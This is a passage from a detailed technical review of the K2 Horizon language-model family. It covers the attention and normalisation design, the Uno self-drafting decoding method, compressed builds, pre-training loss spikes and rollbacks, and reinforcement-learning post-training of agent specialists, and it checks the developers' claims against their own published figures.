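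Other counts of the active parameters are higher. vLLM's *K2-Horizon-375B*, a guide to running the flagship with the open-source program vLLM, gives 26.67 billion, and vLLM's *K2-Horizon-36B* gives 5.95 billion for the 36B-A4B. Both counts include the input and output token tables. For each token, a model looks up only one row of the input table but computes with the whole output table. Without the input table, the count for the 36B-A4B is about 5.3 billion parameters per token, a third more than the "A4B" in its name suggests.

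### Attention and its cache

Attention lets a word such as "it" draw on the earlier noun it refers to. For each token, a layer multiplies the token's numbers by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values using those weights:

weights = softmax(query · keys ÷ √d)

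output = sum of (weight × value)

Here d is the length of a key, which is 128 in all the models except the 0.9B. The queries and keys determine which tokens the information comes from, and the values are the information itself. Each layer has several attention "heads" that do this in parallel. In the 7B model, 32 query heads share eight sets of keys and values.

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the model stores them in a cache instead of recomputing them. With two bytes per number,

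cache per token = 2 × key-value heads × d × layers × 2 bytes

For the 7B model this is 2 × 8 × 128 × 36 × 2, or about 147 kilobytes. A full window of 512K tokens needs 77 gigabytes, more than four times the size of the model's weights. The 7B model is supposed to run on phones, where even 32K tokens of cache would take almost 5 gigabytes. The 0.9B model needs 7.5 gigabytes for its full window, far more than a watch can hold. The intended devices will therefore reach only a fraction of the context windows in the table. vLLM's *K2-Horizon-0.9B* recommends a setting that rescales the 0.9B model's position encoding by a factor of 16 so that it can reach 128K tokens.

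### Grouped normalisation

Layers rescale each token's numbers as they go, which keeps the numbers from growing or shrinking too much. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides every number by the root mean square of all d numbers in the token's vector, where d now stands for the width:

yⱼ = xⱼ ÷ √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) ÷ d)

A typical result is about 1, but an outlier can be much larger. If one number is huge and the rest are close to zero, the divisor is roughly that number divided by √d, so the result is close to √d, or 64 in a model with a width of 4,096. This limit rises with the width, and very large values can make training unstable.

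IFM's Grouped RMSNorm splits the vector into groups and normalises each one separately, so the limit on the magnitude of any single number depends on the size of its group. The 7B model has four groups of 1,024 numbers, which lowers the limit from 64 to 32. The 3.7B, 32B and 36B-A4B models use groups of 1,280, with a limit of about 36. These limits apply before the learned scaling that normally follows.

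The 0.9B model and the flagship have a single group, which makes the method identical to ordinary RMSNorm. This is odd for the flagship, which is the widest of the six and has the highest limit, about 78. *K2-Horizon* credits grouping with substantially more stable training, but does not compare the same model trained with and without it. The evidence across the six models is mixed. The flagship had to return to earlier checkpoints far more often for the length of its training than any other model, but the 7B was also unstable with four groups, and the 0.9B was stable with only one.

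### Mixture-of-Value Attention

Mixture-of-Value Attention (MoVA) applies the idea of experts to the values. In the 36B-A4B, the only model that has it, a sparse layer contains 64 matrices for computing values instead of one. A router picks four for each token and combines their outputs:

value = p₁ · SiLU(xW₁) + p₂ · SiLU(xW₂) + p₃ · SiLU(xW₃) + p₄ · SiLU(xW₄)

The p's are the router's weights, x is the token's vector, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Without SiLU, the four matrices would add up to a single matrix, although a different one for each choice of experts. An expert in a feed-forward layer doesn't need SiLU added because it already contains a function of this kind.

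Each matrix turns the token's 2,560 numbers into 1,024, which is enough for eight heads of 128. The weights in one layer are therefore:

stored: 64 × 2,560 × 1,024 ≈ 168 million

used for one token: 4 × 2,560 × 1,024 ≈ 10.5 million

The cache stays the same size because the layer combines the four outputs before storing them. MoVA also does not change how attention compares queries and keys, so it works with existing fast-attention software.

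The model's published parameter totals match this design if the first three of its 48 layers, which also have dense feed-forward networks, keep an ordinary value matrix and the other 45 use MoVA. The value experts would then account for 7.5 billion parameters, a fifth of the model.

MoVA uses four value matrices instead of one, which increases the number of active parameters by about 0.35 billion, or 8 percent, compared with ordinary attention. MBZUAI's statement that MoVA "improves reasoning without adding more computation" is therefore nearly true. Routing also makes the model more sensitive to small numerical differences, since a slightly different score can select a different expert. IFM's model card, *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, includes a setting that keeps the router's arithmetic the same as in the original checkpoint.

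### The softplus gate

The 36B-A4B also has a gate on its attention output. The gate multiplies each number in the output by a factor that the layer computes from the current token, so the layer can pass on some of what attention has gathered and suppress the rest. Many recent models have such gates, and they usually compute the factor with the sigmoid function, which gives values between 0 and 1. A sigmoid gate can therefore only reduce the output, and at the start of training it roughly halves it.

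IFM uses the softplus function instead:

factor = (1 ÷ β) × ln(1 + e^(βx))

With β = ln 2, this simplifies to log₂(1 + 2ˣ). When x is 0, the factor is log₂ 2 = 1, so an untrained gate leaves attention unchanged. The factor is 0.17 when x is −3 and 3.17 when x is 3, so the gate can amplify attention as well as reduce it.

The theoretical argument for this comes from earlier work, which showed that attention with one head and a suitable gate can express as much as attention with many heads. The gate has to represent the ratio between the two outputs, which can exceed 1, the upper limit of a sigmoid. But another matrix multiplication follows the gate, and a model with a sigmoid gate could learn larger weights there to offset a constant reduction. Only experiments can show how much softplus helps in practice, and *K2-Horizon* does not compare the two functions in its account of the design. Judging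 by the parameter totals, the gate adds about half a billion active parameters, slightly more than MoVA does.

### The 36B-A4B and the dense 32B

IFM's main evidence for the new design is a comparison between the 36B-A4B and the family's dense 32B, which were trained on the same 22-trillion-token corpus. The 36B-A4B has about a seventh as many active parameters. At the end of pre-training, it trailed the 32B by 1.2 to 3.7 points on four tests of knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and code. The two models were closer after mid-training. The table also includes the dense 3.7B, which has almost as many active parameters as the 36B-A4B. Scores are in percent.

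| Test | 3.7B dense | 36B-A4B | 32B dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 80.7 | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 73.0 | 79.5 | 80.3 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 84.4 | 88.9 | 87.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.3 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.3 | 94.9 | 95.8 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.2 | 92.1 | 92.2 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 86.4 | 92.8 | 91.2 |
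| IFEval (following instructions) | 85.7 | 90.7 | 89.3 |

The dense 32B leads on five of the eight tests, by at most 2.4 points. The 36B-A4B needs about as much memory, but reads only 10.6 gigabytes of weights to generate a token, compared with 67 for the 32B. The 36B-A4B is therefore the more efficient choice for anyone with enough memory to run either model.

The comparison is not fully controlled. The K2 Team describes the two models as trained with identical settings, but the 36B-A4B had a peak learning rate more than twice as high and was trained on the text in a different order. It is also half as wide and has 16 fewer layers. The 3.7B is a closer match in some respects, since it has the same width, number of heads and learning rate as the 36B-A4B and was trained on the same batch of text at every step. The 36B-A4B scores 2.6 to 8 points higher than the 3.7B, which shows that the additional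 stored parameters are useful.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of MoVA, and *K2-Horizon* describes no run that changes only MoVA. The 36B-A4B differs from both dense models in its feed-forward experts, value experts and gate. Feed-forward experts alone usually let a model perform much better than its active parameter count would suggest, so they could explain most or nearly all of the result.

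A suitable test would give the value experts' parameters to the feed-forward network instead. In each layer, the 63 additional value matrices have as many parameters as 28 feed-forward experts. IFM could train a model with 128 feed-forward experts per layer and ordinary values, keeping the gate, having the router pick nine experts instead of eight, and using the same batches of text. If the 36B-A4B still performed better, MoVA would be the reason. The model is good and MoVA is a plausible idea, but MBZUAI's claim that it improves reasoning is unproven until someone runs this test.

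Scores published at the launch made the 36B-A4B look better than it was compared with the 32B. The model card *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* gave results for a 32B labelled "Stage1", which scored 36.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer terminal. The 36B-A4B scored 58.6. In the November report the 32B scores 62.6, so the earlier gap came from unfinished post-training, not the design.

### Uno: drafting several tokens at once

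When a model generates text for a single user, the chip spends most of its time reading weights from memory while its arithmetic units sit idle. K2 Think's hosted service addressed this with speculative decoding, in which a separate draft model predicts tokens and the large model checks them. With Uno, the model drafts the tokens itself.

A Uno model contains two sets of weights. The original ones still determine what the model writes. The others are adapters, small matrices that the model adds to the original ones only while drafting:

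drafting matrix = original matrix + 2 × U × D

U and D are long, thin matrices that share an inner dimension of 128, so together they hold far fewer numbers than the original matrix. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Sahoo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced Uno, reports that the adapters have 0.35 billion parameters for Qwen3-8B, which has the same dimensions as the 7B model.

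To train the adapters, the team freezes the original weights and divides existing text into short blocks. The original model receives the real text and gives its probabilities for each token in a block. The model with adapters receives the real text before the block, but random tokens in place of the block, and is trained to match those probabilities in a single pass. Matching them gets harder towards the end of a block because the original model has the real tokens just before each position and the model with adapters doesn't. The method is a form of diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, which turns random noise into a finished result.

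Drafts save time only if the original model accepts them. If p is the original model's probability for each possible token and q is the draft's,

chance of acceptance = 1 − ½ × sum of |p − q|

The training therefore penalises the difference between p and q directly. On Qwen3-8B, this penalty alone gave 2.39 tokens per pass, compared with 2.23 for a more standard distillation loss. Adding the standard loss at one-hundredth of its normal weight raised the first figure only to 2.40. IFM used that mix for K2 Horizon. Training the 7B's adapters took about 60 hours on 64 GPUs, which would cost around $11,500 at $3 per GPU-hour.

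### Why the output stays the same

Each step of text generation takes two passes. In the first, the model drafts a block of tokens. In the second, it uses only its original weights to check the draft from left to right. If the original weights give a token probability p and the draft gave it probability q, the model accepts the token with probability p ÷ q, or always if p is at least as large as q. At the first rejection, it picks a replacement from the tokens for which p is greater than q, in proportion to p − q, and discards the rest of the block.

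Suppose the original model would continue with "Paris" 70 percent of the time and "Lyon" 30 percent, but the draft proposes each half the time. The check always accepts "Paris". It accepts "Lyon" with probability 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60 percent, and otherwise replaces it with "Paris". The final text then contains "Lyon" 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of the time and "Paris" the other 70 percent, the same as without the draft. IFM calls this "lossless" because the draft doesn't change the probabilities, though two runs may still produce different words. A bad draft only makes generation slower.

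The first token in each block comes from the original weights, so the check never rejects it. Each pair of passes therefore produces at least two tokens, and up to B + 1 with a block of B tokens. When many users share a GPU, the model drafts one sequence of four tokens. A single user leaves spare computing power, so the model drafts 16 positions, considers several options for each and checks the 32 most promising prefixes together.

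### Is Uno three times faster?

MBZUAI announced a speed-up of "roughly 3X". *K2-Horizon* reports up to 2.2 times, and only for the 7B model with a single user.

| Model | Tokens per second, one user | Speed-up, one user | Tokens per second in total, 64 requests | Speed-up, 64 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B with Uno | 405 | 2.2 | 5,255 | 1.5 |
| 0.9B with Uno | 681 | 1.2 | 11,848 | 1.2 |

The Uno paper's abstract also gives the figure of 3. But Sahoo and colleagues report lower speed-ups for their models, 2.2 and 1.5 times for one with the K2 7B's architecture and 2.5 and 1.6 times for Qwen3-8B. They also summarise the first pair as over 2 times "across all batch sizes", which contradicts their figure of 1.5 for 64 requests. The launch claim was therefore too high for the 7B and far too high for the 0.9B. IFM has released no adapters for the flagship or the other three models.

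The speed-up is smaller than the number of tokens per pass because drafting and checking take extra work. With one user, the 7B averages 2.7 tokens per pass and the 0.9B averages 1.7. The 0.9B's adapters are also proportionally larger, at about 13 percent of the model's size compared with 5 percent for the 7B, which may be one reason it gains so little. All these measurements come from an H200, a data-centre chip, so they don't show how Uno would perform on a phone or a watch.

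The number of tokens the 7B accepts varies by task, but IFM's sources differ on which tasks are easiest. *K2-Horizon-7B-Uno* (2026), the adapter's model card, gives almost the same average as the technical report but quite different figures for individual tests.

| Test | Tokens per pass, technical report | Tokens per pass, model card |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 4.2 | 2.71 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 3.4 | 2.66 |
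| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 3.1 | 3.08 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 3.1 | 2.23 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 2.4 | 2.96 |
| τ²-Telecom (customer service) | 2.1 | 2.46 |
| Average of all tests | 2.7 | 2.71 |

Factual questions are among the fastest tasks in one source and the slowest in the other. The average draft acceptance rate is more trustworthy, and the team used it to calculate speed. It timed each model writing 8,192 tokens after a prompt of 1,024 random tokens, with drafts accepted at that average rate. This allows a fair comparison between methods, but agents often work with much longer texts.

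Uno's speed advantage over other lossless methods depends on the load. On Qwen3-8B with one user, Sahoo and colleagues measured 445 tokens per second for Uno and 370 for DFlash, a recent method that uses a separate draft model. At full load, Uno's lead shrank to 7 percent. Uno also used about 6 percent less memory because drafting and checking share a cache. Their comparison with Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model, is less fair. They report that Uno's maximum output is 4.6 times Mercury 2's, but they compare Uno at full load with Mercury 2 at ten requests.

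The same paper describes using Uno in reinforcement learning, where models spend much of their time writing attempts. In one experiment, the team trained adapters before reinforcement learning, then kept them fixed while it continued training the original weights. Tokens per pass fell by only 6 percent, and training was up to 40 percent faster for mathematics and code. The speedup was smaller for agents because they spend so much time waiting for tools. The paper leaves the detailed results for a later version.

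### Compressed versions

Storing weights less precisely also reduces how much data a chip has to read. IFM normally stores each weight in 16 bits, but it has also published 23 builds, some of which use as few as four. The builds come in formats for NVIDIA servers, Apple computers and programs such as Ollama that run models on personal machines. On a Mac Studio, a 4-bit version of the 36B-A4B generates about 60 tokens per second and uses 26.5 gigabytes of memory.

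The flagship takes up 758 gigabytes at full precision, about 390 in its 8-bit version and 230 in its 4-bit version. IFM compressed only the experts that the router chooses between, which hold 97 percent of the parameters. When the team tried compressing almost everything else to 8 bits as well, it saved only another 6 gigabytes, and the average score on three tests fell by 0.9 points. Compressing only the experts made no measurable difference to the average score at 8 bits and lowered it by 0.7 points at 4 bits. Each of these test results comes from a single run.

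The 4-bit version uses an NVIDIA format that needs a fixed scale for the numbers entering each expert. The team sets this scale by running sample text through the model and recording the largest value. An expert that the router seldom picks would process little of that text and might later receive larger numbers than the scale allows, so the team sent every sample token through all 192 experts. According to the 8-bit version's Hugging Face page, the usual way of splitting each expert across four or eight GPUs doesn't work for that version. Its format divides the expert's inner width of 1,792 into 14 blocks, and 14 is not divisible by four or eight, so each GPU has to hold whole experts.

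Compression lowers the scores of the smaller models most. In the 4-bit versions for personal machines, the 36B-A4B and the 32B lost nothing on an average of seven tests, but the 7B lost 2.1 points, the 0.9B lost 5.3 and the 3.7B lost 6.9. At 8 bits, the two smallest models lost only 0.9 and 1.8 points, so the 8-bit versions are the better choice where they fit in memory. Compressing the weights doesn't shrink the cache, which still grows with the text. According to *K2-Horizon*, IFM is working on a separate method for that.

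### Routing between models

MBZUAI listed "dynamic model routing" as one of K2 Horizon's three key innovations, alongside MoVA and Uno. This system sends each task to the cheapest suitable model and is separate from the routers that pick experts inside a model.

The announcement gives no further details, such as how the system judges a task's difficulty, whether it can hand a task to a larger model when a smaller one fails, or how much money it saves. The November technical report has no section on routing between models, and none of the code it lists is for routing.

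Such a system would be easier to build because the models share a chat format and tools, and all but the 0.9B share a vocabulary. Switching models in the middle of a conversation would still take extra computation, because the new model can't use the old one's cache and would have to process the whole conversation again. To show that the routing works, IFM would need to publish how often the router picks a model that is too weak for the task, and compare its cost and results with those of using the flagship for everything.

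## How did pre-training go, and what went wrong?

The K2 Team pre-trained the 375B flagship in 450,000 steps, updating its parameters once per batch of about 34 million tokens. Training went wrong so often that the team returned to an earlier checkpoint 40 times. Four of the five smaller models had far less trouble.

### Choosing the settings on small models

Training a model of this size several times to find the best settings would cost too much, so the team tested settings on small models and extrapolated. The most important setting is the learning rate, the size of each adjustment. Too high a rate makes training unstable, and too low a rate wastes data. According to *K2-Horizon*, the best rate for dense models fell roughly with the square root of the number of active parameters:

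learning rate ≈ c ÷ √(active parameters)

When parameters are counted in billions, c is between 0.00068 and 0.00086 for all six K2 Horizon models. The 32B has 4.6 times as many parameters as the 7B, so under the rule its learning rate should be about 2.2 times lower. The team chose 0.00015 for the 32B, half the 0.0003 it chose for the 7B.

The team tested whether mixtures of experts need a different learning rate from dense models by training six-layer models with 4 to 128 experts, two of which processed each token. The best rate varied between about 0.003 and 0.01 but showed no trend as the number of experts increased, and it was the same for the model with 128 experts as for a dense one. This is weak evidence that the same rate suits both kinds of model, because the results were noisy and the models also differed in batch size and length of training.

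The team also had to set the weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step so that the effect of old adjustments fades:

fading time, as a share of the run = 1 ÷ (learning rate × weight decay × number of steps)

For the 7B this is 1 ÷ (0.0003 × 0.06 × 1,100,000), or about 5 percent of the run. For the 32B it is about 10 percent. As with K2-V2, the team chose shorter times for models that train on more tokens per parameter.

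The evidence for the choice of batch size is weaker. The team first planned batches of 67 million tokens for the flagship, close to the 63 million that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had used on a similar amount of text. It tested a scaled-down version of that batch on three small models, then tested a batch half that size. Halving the batch lowered the training loss by 2.7 to 5.1 percent, but on text held back from training, the loss fell by only 1.1 and 0.4 percent in two of the models and rose by 0.1 percent in the third. The team halved the flagship's batch on this basis, which doubled the number of updates to the model from the same amount of text.

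### A learning rate that stays at its peak

Developers normally lower the learning rate during pre-training so that the model's weights settle. IFM did this with K2-V2 and the 0.9B K2 Horizon model. For the other K2 Horizon models, it raised the rate to its peak over the first few thousand steps and kept it there until the end. Developers have to fix the length of a run in advance if the rate will decline gradually, but they can continue a run at a constant rate for as long as they have data.

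The constant learning rate should also make the published checkpoints more useful for research. Springer and colleagues had trouble separating the effect of more training from that of a lower learning rate, and the constant rate largely removes this problem for five of the six models.

Instead of lowering the rate, the team averaged the parameters of the last few checkpoints. For the flagship it used four, 1,500 steps apart. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the total adjustments between one checkpoint and the next, then

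average = first checkpoint + ¾ u₁ + ½ u₂ + ¼ u₃

Three of the four checkpoints include u₁, but only the last includes u₃. Later adjustments therefore count for less in the average, much as they would if the learning rate had fallen. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out this connection in *WSM* and tested it on a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. They trained one copy for 400 billion more tokens with a falling rate, and a second copy at a constant rate with checkpoint averaging. The averaged model scored 64.0 across a range of tests, and the other scored 62.7.

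Besides averaging checkpoints, IFM raised the learning rate back to its peak at the start of mid-training, then lowered it to a tenth of that. Tian and colleagues tried a similar combination and found that it ended up no better than lowering the rate from a single checkpoint. The averaging therefore probably did little for the finished models, though it took almost no compute.

### From 8K to 512K tokens of context

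The team ran all of this on xLLM, its own training software, which it has published. IFM had pre-trained K2-V2 with software based on NVIDIA's Megatron, then used xLLM for that model's mid-training.

At four bytes per number, the flagship's parameters and optimizer states (two numbers for each parameter) take up about 4.5 terabytes, which is too much for 32 H200s to hold. xLLM spreads them over all the GPUs in the job and collects the parameters for each layer just before the layer needs them. The eight GPUs in each server also divide up the matrices and experts within each layer. Dividing layers this way requires a lot of communication, so xLLM does it only within a server, where the links are fastest. It can also split a very long text across several groups of GPUs.

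IFM needed that last method to lengthen the flagship's context window in mid-training. The test scores below are in percent.

| Stage | Context window | Tokens | Learning rate, share of peak | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32K | 1.09 trillion | Falls from 100 to 10 percent | 89.1 | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| 2 | 128K | 0.50 trillion | 10 percent | 89.1 | 78.0 | 89.2 |
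| 3 | 512K | 0.12 trillion | 10 percent | 89.3 | 78.1 | 91.9 |
| 4 | 512K | 0.20 trillion | 10 percent | 89.5 | 84.9 | 92.5 |

From stage 2 onwards, the team set the base frequency of the position encoding to 10 million, the value that had worked for K2-V2. After stage 3, the flagship scored 98.4 percent on the long-text test RULER at 4K tokens, 96.5 at 32K and 90.7 at 128K, compared with 74.6 for K2-V2 at that last length.

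These RULER results stop at 128K, a quarter of the context window IFM advertises. The team says it tested checkpoints only at lengths they had been trained on, but by stage 3 the flagship had been trained on texts of 512K. The 7B's score fell from 91.1 at 32K to 76.9 at 128K, so the models may not work well at 512K.

### Four models on nearly the same curve

The 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. To compare their progress, the team divided each model's loss by its final loss:

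normalised loss = loss at this point ÷ loss at the end of the run

The four curves are nearly the same when plotted against the share of training completed, even though one model is sparse and the models range from 3.8 to 32 billion active parameters.

If this holds for other models, a small model's curve can help predict a larger model's final loss. Suppose the small model's normalised loss is 1.10 after 30 percent of training, and the large model's actual loss at that point is 0.99. The large model should finish at about 0.90 (0.99 ÷ 1.10). In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method at Cerebras to choose the weight decay for a 3.3-billion-parameter model after only 10 percent of training.

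They also used it to find a bug in the loss calculation that appeared only with certain batch sizes. The bug did not visibly raise the loss of a 1.8-billion-parameter model until after 90 percent of training, but the model's normalised curve had begun to drift away from a smaller model's at about 60 percent, when the job restarted on a different set of machines.

The normalisation makes every curve end at 1, so only agreement earlier in training is evidence. Bergsma and colleagues also found that curves match when models have the same learning-rate schedule, fading time and number of tokens per parameter. The four K2 Horizon models share a schedule, but they range from about 680 tokens per parameter for the 32B to 5,800 for the 3.7B, so by this finding their curves should differ somewhat. Perhaps all four trained for so long that most of each curve is nearly flat, which would make differences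 hard to see. Small gaps matter because the choice of batch size depended on loss differences of about 1 percent.

### Loss spikes and rollbacks

The flagship's loss was about 0.9 for much of pre-training, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of roughly 41 percent. The team measured loss spikes, the sudden jumps that had also troubled K2-65B, in the same way as for K2-V2:

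z = (loss − recent median) ÷ (1.4826 × typical deviation)

The typical deviation is the median distance of recent losses from their median, and the factor of 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A spike episode starts when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

In one harmless spike, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step. But in another, which began at step 84,114, it climbed to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The run continued to step 84,547 before the team went back to step 82,001 and trained through the same stretch again without trouble.

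In the table, a rollback means going back more than 250 steps, the usual interval between checkpoints. The flagship has two rows because the team changed the training data partway through and restarted the step count.

| Run | Steps | Spike episodes in the final run | Spike episodes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
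| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36B-A4B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 13.8 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 4.6 |

In the flagship's first phase, 69 percent of the spike episodes were on branches that the team discarded, so they never affected the finished model. In the second phase, the share was 35 percent. The flagship's longest rollback was 4,217 steps. The team once rolled the 7B back 22,124 steps, discarding about 440 billion tokens of training.

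K2-V2 had most of its spikes in the first 40 percent of pre-training. The 7B had 43 percent of its spikes then, about what one would expect if they were spread evenly. The team suspects that the 7B's constant learning rate explains the difference. The 0.9B supports this explanation, since its learning rate fell and 91 percent of its spikes came early. But the 0.9B is also much smaller than the other models and was trained on far less text, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

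The team checked whether the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly a batch pushes the parameters to change, could predict spikes. A high norm roughly doubled the odds of a spike within the next ten steps but did not help predict later ones. The high norm may itself be part of the spike. It would also be a poor warning sign, because fewer than one in 750 steps in the first phase started a spike, so most warnings would be false even at doubled odds.

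Mid-training, with its lower learning rate, was more stable, and the flagship needed only three rollbacks. But problems don't always show up in the loss. Partway through the first stage of the 3.7B model's mid-training, its MMLU-Pro score fell by about 28 points and its GSM8K score by 15, with no spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested.

### Stuck near step 199,500

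A monitoring program checks the flagship's loss every 30 minutes. It restarts the run from a recent checkpoint if the loss stays above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeds 1.2 at least once. Those thresholds suit only the first phase. The second phase used different text, and its loss still averaged 0.98 at the end, so even a healthy run would have met the ten-step condition much of the time.

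Late in the first phase, automatic restarts stopped working. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18, higher than the 12.4 that guessing at random among the model's 250,624 tokens would give. The team resumed the run from step 199,500 ten times. Six of those attempts reached step 199,538, and five of the six spiked within the next few steps. The team then went back to step 196,000, and the run got past the point where the loss had spiked.

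More spikes followed a few hundred steps later. The run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times and got past the spikes only after a rollback to step 200,000. The team deliberately set no limit on the monitor's restarts, so that engineers could recognize a bad checkpoint from repeated failures at the same step. Each failed attempt can add another spike episode to the count for discarded branches, so this stretch may account for much of the 69 percent.

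*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the start of another model's training to bad text, such as a single token repeated over the whole context. Bad text alone probably doesn't explain the flagship's trouble. If the longer replay used the same batches, the model trained on the same text without a spike, so its state must have mattered too. That state was probably slightly different in the longer replay, because small rounding differences build up over thousands of steps.

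*COPUS* (2026) reports that when Google's PaLM model had loss spikes, Google went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch that had set them off. That might not have helped here. In experiments reported in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), skipping the batch only delayed the next failure by a few steps, even though spikes depended heavily on individual tokens and their context.

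### What outsiders can check

Developers seldom publish this much about failed training. Meta's logs for its OPT models are an early exception. More often, a technical report contains a short summary. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes another large sparse model, reports a single loss spike in the whole run, but that number can't be compared with IFM's because there is no common definition of a spike. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) discloses more. Some of that model's experts stopped receiving tokens in early runs. The developers were short of time and made six changes at once, so it's hard to know which of them helped.

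IFM has published training logs for all six models, including eight runs for the flagship. The logs include the loss at every step, so a reader could count spikes by another definition, work out how many of the discarded spikes came after step 199,500, or measure the gaps between the four normalised curves.

Replaying the failure would be harder, because the checkpoint from step 199,500 probably hasn't been published. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but usually kept only one every 5,000 steps, and it has published 68 for the flagship across all stages of training. K2-65B's first bad spike, which lasted about 34 checkpoints, is easier to study because, according to LLM360's *K2 Spike 2*, each damaged checkpoint comes with a healthy one for comparison.

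## How were the models trained to work as agents?

An agent is a model that uses tools in steps: it runs a command or a search, reads the result and decides what to do next, sometimes over dozens of turns. The flagship could do some of this after mid-training, which included records of other models using tools, but it solved only 37.8 percent of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the test of work in a computer terminal. Post-training, with 8.6 days of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 4.7 days of reinforcement learning (RL), raised that to 70.2 percent. About three quarters of the improvement came during SFT, when the model imitated records of other models at work.

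### Five specialists

The K2 Team made five copies of the mid-trained flagship and used RL to train each one on a different kind of work. IFM calls these copies "experts" or "specialists". The second name avoids confusion with the small sub-networks inside a mixture of experts.

| Specialist | What it practised | What scored its attempts | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Answering hard questions by searching and reading web pages | A language model that knew the correct answer | 32 |
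| Knowledge work | Producing files, such as documents, in an isolated workspace | A language model that inspected the files | 32 |
| Tool use | Working with live databases, sometimes for a simulated customer | Programs that checked the final state, and a language model | 128 |
| Scientific reasoning | Solving problems in a single response, mainly in mathematics, science and coding | Programs, with GPT-OSS-120B as a fallback | 16 |
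| Instruction following | Obeying detailed instructions, and answering or declining factual questions | Programs and a language model | 8 |

The team trained on different domains in separate runs because it feared that fast progress in one domain would come at the expense of others, and that bad habits would spread. Separate runs also let different groups of engineers work on different clusters with their own settings. Training one model on everything at once, however, would have let it use a skill from one domain in the others straight away.

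IFM did train on mixed tasks for Jais 3, a set of Arabic models built on K2 Horizon. *Jais 3* (2026) compares this with training on one skill after another. Mixed training raised the AIME 2025 score by 25 points. Sequential training raised it by 7 and lowered the score on school mathematics in English by at least 10. Mixed training can therefore work, at least on short tasks that a program can score. But the Jais team ran each version only once and did not test merged specialists, so the results don't show which method would have been best for K2 Horizon.

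### Learning from a group of attempts

The team used a variant of GRPO, the algorithm behind K2 Think. An attempt's advantage is again how far its score is above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations. Suppose four attempts to correct a customer's booking score 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so the advantages are +1.39, +0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. Training makes the choices in the first two attempts more likely and those in the last two less likely. This includes the choices in the third attempt, which was partly successful but scored below average.

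Agents' attempts vary greatly in length, and waiting for the slowest one would leave many GPUs idle. For the agentic specialists, the team therefore kept generating attempts while it updated the weights. When new weights arrived, an unfinished attempt paused briefly and continued with them. The team discarded any attempt with a token from weights more than five updates old, and corrected for smaller differences:

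ratio = p_now ÷ p_then, or 2 if that is smaller

objective = average over attempts of [average over the model's tokens of (ratio × advantage × ln p_now)]

Here p_then is the token's probability under the weights that generated it, and p_now is its probability under the current weights. Training adjusts the weights to increase the objective, treating the ratio as fixed. If a token in the best attempt had a probability of 20 percent then and has 30 percent now, the current model would generate it more often than the older one. The ratio corrects for this by multiplying the token's advantage by 1.5, from 1.39 to 2.08. The cap of 2 prevents a few tokens with very large ratios from dominating the update.

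Averaging over the tokens in each attempt keeps long attempts from counting more than short ones. The average leaves out text from tools or simulated customers, since the model didn't write it.

IFM built and published software called RL360 to run this training. An early version could handle only about 1,024 attempts at once because the programs that managed the conversations and the agents' isolated workspaces could not keep up with the GPUs. The team then spread that work over many processes.

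RL360 also has to distinguish the model's mistakes from system failures. If an attempt scores zero because its workspace crashed, the model learns to avoid choices that may have been correct. RL360 therefore discards the whole group of attempts when a workspace crashes. Keeping the surviving attempts would bias the average, because crashes are more common in long attempts with many tool calls.

### How much did practice help?

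The knowledge-work specialist improved most, with its average score on training tasks rising from 69.3 to 80.3 percent. The algorithm optimised a version of this score that included penalties for faulty tool calls. That version rose from 58.9 to 80.2, and about half of the gain came from cleaner calls. The share of attempts containing a malformed call or a call to a nonexistent tool fell from 32 percent to almost zero after about 30 training steps.

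The tool-use specialist's score rose from 47.3 to 53.0 percent, and the search specialist's from 55.4 to 61.8. But the search figures exclude attempts that ran out of space in the 96,000-token context window, and the share of such attempts rose from 14 to 22 percent. If they count as zero, the search score rises only from 47.6 to 47.9. Still, the search specialist gained three points on BrowseComp, a separate test of finding facts on the web, so the training probably helped somewhat.

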